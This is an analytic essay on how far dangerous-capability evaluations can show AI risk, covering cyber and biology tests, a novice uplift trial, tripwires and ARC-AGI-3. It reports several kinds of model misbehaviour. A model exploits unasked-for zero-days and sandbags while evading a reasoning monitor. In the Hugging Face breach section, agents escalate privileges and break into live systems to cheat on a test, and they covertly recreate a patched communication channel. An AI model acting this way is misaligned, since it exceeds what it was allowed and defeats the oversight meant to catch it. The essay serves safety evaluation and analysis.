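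On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the change to further evidence and evaluations, though it doesn't make clear which results the company already had in early August.

The first came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but it may have seen some of the flaws in training, which makes the score weaker evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one, and used that to take control.

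OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for. In the third group of results, from expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. It combined them into attacks that escaped the browser's protections and gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

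The most important difference is between exploiting known flaws and finding unknown ones. Exploiting a flaw that someone else has described is one of the skills Critical requires, but finding a zero-day and turning it into a working attack is most of what the first condition describes. OpenAI still had to judge whether success against a few targets implied success against "many" critical systems.

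OpenAI's knowledge of Astra's abilities probably changed much more over those 25 days than the abilities themselves did. If OpenAI had waited for firm evidence before tightening its controls, staff would have worked with the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

The Critical designation did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra either. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this was the first time any model had posed a Critical risk under the framework, and that OpenAI was restricting the model's advanced cyber abilities. Two days later OpenAI began the release, arguing that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The designation therefore described what the model could do, while the case for release depended on what users could get it to do and whether it would attempt an attack on its own.

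### Building a harder test

The most obvious response to a saturated test is to write a harder one. If the new test covers another skill that the harm requires, and the model fails it, the developer again has a reason to be reassured.

The objection is that this gains only a little time. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* recounts that researchers released the biology benchmark LAB-Bench in July 2024, and that by September an OpenAI model scored 75% on correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79% of human experts. Harder tests also tend to be more difficult for experts to calibrate. To check whether Astra had Critical ability in biology, OpenAI used three new tests of biological design and one older test. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, but OpenAI had set the thresholds for the new tests partly through internal discussion and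 a survey of 14 outside experts, and it called the choice difficult.

A hard test can also fail for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test on which Astra scored zero and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. The model had to pick out the proteins that would bind, without being told how many there were. Some interim versions inferred from a variable name in the test software that there was only one.

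A company that changes the warning threshold on an existing test as its models approach it invites suspicion, and should expect outsiders to ask for its reasoning in detail. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed the threshold in its virus protocol trial from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8. A future model whose users averaged three failures would have set off the old warning but not the new one. Anthropic had said in November that it might revise the threshold. After further analysis and advice from experts, it thought the new one better reflected the difficulty of carrying out a complex written protocol in a laboratory. The change did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures.

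Harder tests also depend on the model trying. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging. The result makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, though it doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being told to.

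A better test can still be worth building if it measures something closer to the harm. OpenAI learned much more from the 20 recent V8 flaws than it would have from another set of old ones. For AI research, a useful equivalent would be tasks that take a competent person a week or two, because Anthropic thought its models still couldn't sustain long projects.

### Asking experts

Experts can notice weaknesses that short tests miss. Anthropic's staff reported that Opus 4.6 had trouble revising its plans and keeping track of large bodies of code, and that it missed consequences of its changes that no test covered. These weaknesses, which a score of 0.612 doesn't measure, are relevant to whether it could replace a colleague.

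Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected to how much weight Anthropic put on such judgements for Opus 4.5. He agreed that the model was very probably below the thresholds, but said he would have been much less sure had he read only the system card. His confidence came largely from assuming that the model was a fairly continuous improvement on earlier ones, and from outside measurements of how long a task AI models can complete.

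Greenblatt objected mainly to the survey's threshold. Anthropic would have treated the result as an all-clear even if almost half of the staff had thought the model could replace a junior researcher. He argued that even if only a quarter thought so, there would already be a substantial chance that they were right. Three months later, the first answers for Opus 4.6 exceeded that level, with five of the 16 staff (31%) saying a replacement was likely or already possible. The number dropped to zero only after Anthropic contacted those five. By Greenblatt's standard, the details of those conversations matter a great deal, but Anthropic published only a brief summary.

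Anthropic's staff are also judging their employer's product, and may underrate a model that could replace them or overrate one they helped build. Greenblatt suggested giving participants at least a week or two with the model, publishing the exact questions, and lowering the threshold. For biology, he wanted more outside review because much of the evidence was hard for outsiders to interpret.

Greenblatt also used expert judgement. He weighed trends, outside data and his own assumptions, and reached the same verdict as Anthropic. His agreement supports the verdict but doesn't resolve his objection that readers of the system card could not have reached it with much confidence from the published evidence. An outside expert with access to the transcripts could check whether the staff's reasons were good, but could check very little from a vote count alone.

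### Treating the capability as present

A developer can also apply the safeguards without settling the question, as Anthropic did for Opus 4 and OpenAI did for Astra in early August. This makes sense when adding unnecessary safeguards does much less harm than leaving out necessary ones.

Doubt about how to interpret a score can be enough to justify a precaution. Astra scored 63% on one of OpenAI's laboratory knowledge tests, below the expert mark of 80%. But it had refused many of the questions, and a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, and Astra exceeded the marks on three of the four tests for High ability in biology instead of two. OpenAI treated Astra as having High ability as a precaution, while noting that two of the tests might be saturated and that laboratory studies could change the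 conclusion.

The main objection is that safeguards also hinder people who pose no threat. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with security. Defenders who need to find flaws before attackers do could lose time. And if developers apply the strongest safeguards to every model, users and regulators may stop paying attention when a company says a model needs them.

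Developers can reduce some of these drawbacks by giving vetted users more access, as OpenAI planned to do for defensive security work. They can also loosen the safeguards if better evidence shows that the model lacks the ability. A reversible precaution is much easier to defend than one that becomes permanent because nobody runs the study that would settle whether the model has the ability.

Treating a capability as present when in doubt is practical only if the required safeguards already exist. Anthropic was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 and CBRN-4 thresholds. It prepared the documents required for AI R&D-4 anyway, but it judged that the model had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold and kept it at ASL-3. The AI R&D-4 precaution mainly required a report, since the necessary security was already in place. That may explain the different treatment, although Anthropic didn't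 give it as a reason. If the safeguards for the next level are years away, treating a capability as present would mean holding the model back.

### Moving the argument to safeguards

In February 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was partly right. Within three months Anthropic could no longer make one for Opus 4 at the ASL-3 level, and a year later OpenAI was treating a model as High in cybersecurity. But in February 2026 Anthropic was still making inability arguments at the next level up, though it was finding them harder to make. OpenAI was still making them in September, when it placed Astra below Critical in biology and below High in the ability to improve AI. Inability arguments have failed one threshold at a time, and those that remain depend more on judgement.

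Once an inability argument fails, the developer has to argue that the model won't cause harm even though it could. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said the new claim is that the AI cannot do dangerous things while people are watching it very closely. For Astra, OpenAI aimed to stop attackers from using the model and to stop the model from taking unauthorized actions by itself. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added software to detect misuse, and monitored the model's reasoning and actions so it could stop a task.

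One objection is that tests of safeguards have the same weaknesses as tests of ability. In one set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, a large improvement. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past the detection software, so the true figure could be much lower and can't be calculated from the refusal rate alone.

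The evidence about Astra's own behaviour has a similar gap. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, along with a tempting way to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried such an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In a later revision of the system card, OpenAI cautioned that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

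Chan thought in early 2025 that developers were "not at all" ready to rely on such tests, though they have since built many more of them. Safeguards do have a practical advantage over inability, because developers can fix a flawed safeguard while people are using the model but usually cannot remove an unexpected ability at that point. Monitoring can also reveal attacks that no tester thought of. The advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief can remove the safeguards.

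Monitoring also relies on a form of the inability argument, because it works only if the model cannot hide what it is doing. OpenAI tested this by asking Astra to solve difficult mathematics problems secretly while it worked on a programming task. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra cannot do complex reasoning covertly. However, Astra did evade the monitors in some sabotage tests when told to. The AI Security Institute also found that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol could, with a time horizon of about 31 minutes compared with under four. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and noted that the 31-minute figure might be inflated. If the trend is real, monitors that depend on written reasoning will have less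 of it to check with each generation of models.

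## Can any test show that danger is at hand?

Whether a test result is sufficient depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Breaking into a simulated company network is enough to show that a model can attack networks of that kind. It is weaker evidence that the model would help a particular criminal, who may already have good tools or may never get onto a network. It is even weaker evidence that a ruinous cyberattack is coming, because that depends on who wants to attack, what they attack and how well the target defends itself.

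The evidence in biology weakens in the same order. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models use software tools to do biological work, the leading models match or exceed human experts. One OpenAI model also wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. How much models help novices is less clear. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet, but it describes the evidence on laboratory work as mixed. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one, or released a pathogen.

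### The hardest test that anyone could run

Most tests are much easier than a real attack, so a low score is reassuring but a high score is only weak evidence of danger. To prepare for high scores, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes tripwires, which are capabilities that a model should not have until its developer has strong, possibly costly safeguards in place. It pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of that capability that people could in principle run and use within a year or so.

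One of his tripwires is the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal experiment would give talented amateurs the model, basic equipment, and some money and time, tell them to make and release such a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. That experiment would be too dangerous to run, so the limit eval stays as close to it as safety allows. Participants attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the process, using a harmless substitute for the pathogen.

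For cyberattacks, Karnofsky suggests recruiting experts like those who staff a moderately resourced state programme. With the model's help, they would attack real organizations that had agreed to be targets and try to match what the best intelligence services have achieved. A narrower limit eval would give vulnerability researchers early access to a model and measure whether they found and exploited flaws much faster.

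A model that passes a limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, because success in a controlled setting doesn't guarantee success outside it. Evaluators have no practical way to settle the doubt, because the limit eval is already the hardest test they can run. Karnofsky concludes that the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

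This argument is about how to act under uncertainty, and it doesn't make a pass sufficient for danger. The probability of danger after a pass still depends on the prior. The near-sufficient trigger in the earlier worked example raised a 10% prior to 77%, but it would raise a 0.1% prior only to about 3%. Someone who starts that low could accept Karnofsky's advice only because the possible harm is so large. He allows for this by choosing tripwires that could plausibly lead to catastrophes costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

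The limit can also change. A team that could not build a realistic test this year may be able to next year, and a model that passed the old test may fail the new one. The developer therefore has reason to review the safeguards later, but no reason to go without them in the meantime.

### Working back to cheaper tests

Limit evals are slow and expensive, so Karnofsky also uses them to design ordinary tests. Once a team has described a limit eval, it looks for a simpler task that a model must be able to do to pass. For example, a model that cannot exploit a single known flaw presumably cannot carry out an attack that depends on exploiting several. A computer can score the simpler task, and if the model fails it, the team can skip the limit eval.

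The reasoning assumes that a model with the dangerous capability would pass the limit eval, and that a model that would pass the limit eval would also pass the cheap test. If both assumptions are true, a model that fails the cheap test lacks the capability, though passing doesn't show that a model has it. Neither assumption holds perfectly in practice. Suppose 10% of models with the capability would fail the limit eval, and the cheap test would miss 5% of the rest. The cheap test could then miss up to 14.5% of models with the capability (10% plus 5% of the remaining 90%).

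The method is less reliable when the limit eval involves people, because a person can make up for what the model lacks. A novice might notice that the model's advice is wrong, or find the answer in a video. A skill that the model would need if it worked alone may then be helpful rather than necessary.

### Simulating the threat

The Frontier Model Forum's "threat simulation assessments" rehearse a large part of an attack. They can test people or a model working alone. In one example, biology novices attempt technical tasks relevant to engineering a pathogen, with or without AI. In another, a model has to find new vulnerabilities in test software and build a complete attack without human guidance.

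These tests come closest to measuring the harm, but the Forum acknowledges that there is no agreed way to convert their results into a level of risk. An analyst can measure how much better people do with the model, then combine this with estimates of how many people would attempt the attack and how often they would succeed in real conditions. Or they can ask experts and forecasters how much a given result would change their estimates of the harm. Both methods depend heavily on judgement.

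Success in a simulation may also overstate the danger, because the organizers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and the materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. Failure may understate it, if the study was too small or a slightly different scenario would have suited the model better. Because simulations take too many resources to run on every model, the Forum suggests running them periodically to assess the risk from AI models in general, then applying the results to representative models.

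### Why the novice trial is a weak all-clear

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest published simulation of this kind and closely resembles the limit eval that Karnofsky described a year earlier. All 153 novices had four hours of training in using LLMs before the researchers randomly assigned them to one of the two groups. The LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used an LLM.

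In the LLM group, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus), compared with 6.6% of those without LLMs. The LLM group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with LLMs and 55% without, and the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner.

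Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that LLMs would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean LLMs reduce the chance of success by about a quarter, to 2.62. They estimated an 86% probability that LLMs help at least somewhat.

The trial is only weakly reassuring because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the much lower rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

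Only nine people completed the sequence, four of them with LLMs. If LLMs made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance of exactly four coming from the LLM group was about 25%. If LLMs doubled the odds of finishing, about two thirds of the finishers should have come from the LLM group, and the chance of exactly four was about 10%. The likelihood ratio for a doubling against no effect is therefore about 0.4. An analyst who had thought the two equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of about 29%. A failed precursor test in the earlier worked example was much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.07.

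Participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. Forty percent of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing cell culture might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But participants who used LLMs more did no better in cell culture, so more use alone may not have helped. The design also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and Hong and colleagues had simplified the DNA assembly.

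Most importantly, the models were from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models' mistakes had hindered participants more than the original analysis suggested. In that analysis, 56 of the 60 LLM users who requested materials for the DNA task had asked for the right fragments, but only 12 completed the task, which made poor laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. The participants' notebooks showed that many had also requested wrong fragments and then used them. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate for the practical work could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

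If better advice had led all 60 to the right fragments and method, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right fragments and method despite bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work. But since the 2026 models give better advice, Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find a larger effect. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published.

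### How much would a positive result have shown?

Even if the LLM group had done much better, a pandemic would not necessarily have been likely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how much different results would change the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. To count, the outbreak had to kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage.

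Before learning the trial's results, the median forecaster put this risk at 0.3%. In a follow-up survey, Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine that a new trial found a fivefold effect, with 25% of the LLM group completing the core tasks compared with 5% of the internet group. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. When the forecasters imagined that half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

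So the forecasters judge that a result almost everyone would call a pass is far from sufficient for the outcome. The other conditions for harm would still have to hold, and the outcome also includes accidental laboratory leaks, most of which have little to do with novices and chatbots. Still, taken at face value, the rise from 0.3% to 0.7% in the chance of at least 100,000 deaths adds at least 400 expected deaths in one year, which could justify substantial safeguards.

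These figures are opinions, and the same forecasters had been wrong about the trial. Their median prediction was that 27% of the LLM group would finish, about five times the actual figure. The virologists had predicted 40%. After learning the results, most forecasters lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk or left it unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### A simulated attack on a company

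Evaluators can design tests that more closely resemble the actual harm in cybersecurity, because a model can carry out the whole attack using a computer. The 32-step attack on the cyber range runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole simulated network, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

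The difference between three and six successes could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before, so the improvement is probably real. The earlier version had failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI had declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial ones.

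Three complete attacks are enough to show that a model can carry out an attack of this kind, whatever happened in the other seven attempts. They don't show that it could do the same to a well-run company. The ranges had no human defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. The networks were also small, and the model started with access to them and instructions to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once given access, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

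The range was not a limit eval in Karnofsky's sense, because harder tests were feasible. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses, and to track how AI performs in authorized attacks on real systems. If a model completed a defended range, it would be much harder to maintain that well-defended companies are safe. AISI's measurements also probably understate what models can do, because it limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

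### What the Hugging Face breach proves

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 had some of the realism that the ranges lacked. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gave themselves greater privileges and moved from system to system to get information that helped them cheat on a test. Nobody had built these systems to be broken into or given the models access to them.

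The breach proves that AI agents could break into a real company's live systems. Because it happened, an analyst can conclude this without a prior or a false alarm rate. The breach also shows that models could do this without anyone telling them to attack that company, which neither of AISI's ranges tested.

The breach doesn't prove that a catastrophe is near. We can't tell from one success how often such an attack would fail, and another company's defences might have stopped it. The models were also trying to pass a test, whereas someone who wanted to shut down a power grid would have to get into different systems, understand the machinery they control, and do lasting damage before the operators regained control. The breach makes it more plausible that models could do some of this, but it provides no direct evidence of the later steps. It also doesn't show what a criminal could get a released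 model to do, since the developer may have added safeguards before release.

People can make the opposite mistake and dismiss the breach because it did limited damage. Analysts might previously have doubted that one condition for a catastrophic attack beginning with a break-in was met, and the breach makes it much more likely that it is. The breach should therefore raise estimates of the risk of such an attack, even though it is far from sufficient to cause a catastrophe.

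### The more certain the sign, the later it tends to come

If the feared outcome is that AI agents break into a company without instructions, the breach was a sufficient trigger with no lead time, because it was the outcome itself. An earlier sign was more ambiguous. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the breach, while working on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage, fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days, agents had recreated the communication channel, which they later used during the breach.

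OpenAI had time to act on the earlier activity, even though it was not sufficient evidence that agents would attack another company. Someone who predicted such an attack at the time could easily have been wrong.

A sign comes closer to being sufficient as more of the conditions for the harm are met, which leaves fewer obstacles between the sign and the harm. Most of the signs that would convince a sceptic, such as a successful attack on a real target, therefore come late. There are exceptions. If someone steals a model's weights, for example, the developer may be certain that it has lost control of the model months before the thief does any damage.

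Convincing tests also take longer to run. Luca Righetti, one of the novice trial's two senior authors, discussed this problem in a post for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. Four new frontier models came out while the novices were in the laboratory, and Hong and colleagues published their results nearly eight months after the first session. A developer usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

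Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that developers run on every model. Suppose a dangerous model appears just after one trial begins. The next trial starts six months later, takes two months to run and perhaps another month to analyse, so nobody has a result for nine months. If the developer only then starts three months of work on safeguards, the model will have been available without them for a year. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten its safeguards. He says this doesn't apply to releases that cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights.

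In the earlier worked example, a model that passed the troubleshooting test had a 26% chance of being dangerous, and one that passed the supervised trial had a 77% chance. Suppose the first result comes 12 months before the danger and the second three months before, and that safeguards take six months to build. A developer that waits for the trial will be much more confident that it needs the safeguards, but will finish them three months late. If it starts after the first result instead, it will have them in time, but 74% of the time it won't have needed them.

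If we ignore errors in the trial, starting early is worthwhile when the expected harm from three unprotected months with a dangerous model is more than about 2.8 times (0.74 divided by 0.26) the cost of the safeguards. Errors in the trial strengthen the case for starting early, because in the example 70% of dangerous models would never set off the second sign.

Righetti therefore separates when to start developing safeguards from when they must work reliably. He argues that developers should build and test them before a trial shows an urgent need, partly because early use gives developers time to adjust the safeguards so they block fewer legitimate scientific questions. An ambiguous benchmark result can justify starting that work, even if it would not justify restricting a model that many scientists already use.

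## Are milestones on the way to general AI precursors or triggers?

Early signs are even harder to interpret when the outcome is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do or learn whatever a person can. People disagree about what would count as AGI, and therefore about which tests a system would have to pass first. A milestone is a necessary precursor only if every AGI must have reached it, and a sufficient trigger only if any system that reaches it must be AGI or about to become AGI.

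### How to choose a canary

*Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) proposes a method for choosing the milestones most worth watching. Experts name milestones on the way to some major advance, then draw a causal map with an arrow from each milestone to the others it helps bring about. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows serve as early warnings, or "canaries", because progress on them should lead to progress on many others.

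Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They interviewed 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or AI-focused computer science and the rest in fields such as neuroscience, animal cognition and philosophy. They asked what deep learning, the method behind today's models, could not do. They didn't ask for milestones directly because experts have no training in predicting the path to human-level AI. They turned each limitation into a milestone, which gave them more than 30, from grammar to causal reasoning.

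One canary on their map is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge so that a system can retrieve, update and reuse it. An arrow leads from compact representations to flexible memory, since a system can't store everything it sees in full detail. Arrows lead from flexible memory to five abilities: reinterpreting old data, learning from changing data, learning continuously, making analogies, and acting in environments where rewards come long after the actions that earned them.

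Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves, using limitations the experts supplied, and they present it as one of many possible maps. They warn that a large and varied group of experts might never agree on a single map, and that machine learning researchers may overrate the problems they work on. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024), a later version of the work, adds that the method assumes some delay between a canary and what follows. In some cases the remaining milestones might come too quickly for anyone to prepare.

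### What does an arrow mean?

In the first version, an arrow from A to B means only that progress on A makes progress on B more likely. But Cremer and Whittlestone explain some arrows in stronger terms, for example by saying that an agent must be able to store and modify past data to learn continuously. In the later version, they let experts specify that an arrow means A is necessary for B. They also let a milestone qualify as a canary if it is a bottleneck, meaning that an important later milestone can be reached only through it.

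A bottleneck is a necessary precursor, but a milestone with many arrows leading from it may not be. Suppose flexible memory helps with five abilities, but developers could also produce each of them by retraining the model every night. Flexible memory would then have five arrows without being necessary for any of them. Another milestone might have only one arrow and still be necessary, because nothing else leads to the next step. The number of arrows therefore measures a milestone's influence, but to show that the milestone is necessary, the experts would have to rule out every other way of reaching the next one.

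The map also doesn't show how arrows combine. If two arrows point to continuous learning, it might require both of the earlier abilities or only one. In Mackie's notation, this is the difference between "A and X" and "A or Y". The absence of flexible memory rules out continuous learning only if both abilities are required.

The map doesn't support treating the canaries as sufficient for general AI. A system could have every canary and still lack another milestone, or something that none of the 25 experts mentioned. A canary is therefore a reason to prepare, which is how Cremer and Whittlestone want people to use it. They would rather spend too much monitoring canaries that turn out to be false alarms than miss a major advance.

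### Have AI systems passed the canaries?

The first version named flexible memory and symbol-like representations as canaries. Symbol-like representations are abstract descriptions whose parts a system can separate and recombine. The later version added a third canary, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as another agent's intentions. Cremer and Whittlestone left the design of tests to future work, so there is no agreed way to tell whether a model has passed any of the three.

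Recent models seem to have some of each. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of AI tests, had GPT-6 Astra play puzzle games that came without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model invented its own algebraic shorthand to record objects, positions, rules and plans. This shorthand seems to be a symbol-like representation, and working out a game's hidden rules and goal requires something like the third canary.

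It is less clear whether Astra has flexible memory. It chose which notes to carry forward during a game, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes during long programming jobs and search its earlier work. But these notes are text stored outside the neural network, and the experts had been asked what deep learning itself could not do. Astra may have largely passed this canary if all that matters is what the whole system can do, but not if the network itself must update what it has learned.

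A model's abilities can also be indirect evidence that it has passed a canary, depending on what the map's arrows mean. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. On the map, mathematical reasoning depends on symbol-like representations. If that arrow means necessity, the proof shows that Astra has such representations. If it means only influence, Astra may have learned to do mathematics without them.

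### ARC-AGI as a test of general intelligence

The link to AGI is clearer for ARC Prize's tests. *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, so the tests use puzzles that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge. A system that could learn anything as efficiently as people do could also learn these puzzles, so passing the tests is necessary for AGI by this definition.

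When ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3, the third version of its test, in July 2025, it wrote of the difference between human and AI performance, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs* quoted the statement. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, published before Astra's release, the game developer Lukas Donkers, who worked on the test, said that a perfect result would not mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident it had not while the test remained unsolved.

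Each environment in ARC-AGI-3 is a game with several levels, played on a grid of coloured squares. The player has to discover the rules and the goal. According to the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, the score for a completed level is the ratio of the human number of actions to the AI's, squared, up to a cap. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore gets 25% for that level. The best model at the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% overall.

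Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, so it must have left most of the levels unfinished rather than finishing them slowly. ARC Prize stopped a model once it had used five times the typical human number of actions on a level, so even the slowest success would earn about 4%.

A score a little below 100% would be harder to interpret. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the environments, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each environment completed it. No single person had to solve them all. A system that solved 90% of them might do better than most people, so a perfect score can't be necessary for human-level ability.

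### Did the failures show inability?

Even a score near zero can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it remembers. On a variant of one environment, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On another environment, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that a harness can contain strategies from its human designers that don't carry over to unfamiliar games, so it decided not to use one for official scores. That is a good reason not to credit the model with the 97.1%, but the result also shows that the original 0% didn't come from an inability to see the board or choose moves.

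OpenAI raised a similar objection about its own model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. These settings apply to any long task, so they are harder to dismiss as human help with the puzzles.

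By the time Astra came out on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize was reporting scores from two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW also corrected its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% there.

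Whether Astra has met the necessary condition therefore depends on which harness counts. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the test in the Standard harness. Astra hasn't done so, and on that view its failures are still evidence that it isn't AGI. But a person playing the games remembers their earlier reasoning, so the Provider Adapter harness is arguably the fairer comparison. In that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels at its highest reasoning setting, and ARC Prize accepts that by this measure it surpassed human parity.

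### What the pass shows

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalization, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. A system can get a top score on a test without having every ability that AGI requires. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside them. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI.

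A model might also pass by practising on similar puzzles. ARC Prize suspects this happened with the first two versions of the test, whether or not developers intended it. In its reasoning on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours. ARC Prize keeps most of the ARC-AGI-3 games private and makes them differ from the public ones, which makes practice less useful. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar invented games.

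A high test score can be close to sufficient evidence for a narrower conclusion while being far from sufficient for AGI. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version of the ARC-AGI test in December 2024, the test's creator, François Chollet, wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that o3 was not AGI and still failed some very easy tasks. But ARC Prize took the result as a sign that AI models had begun to reason through unfamiliar problems instead of relying on memorized patterns.

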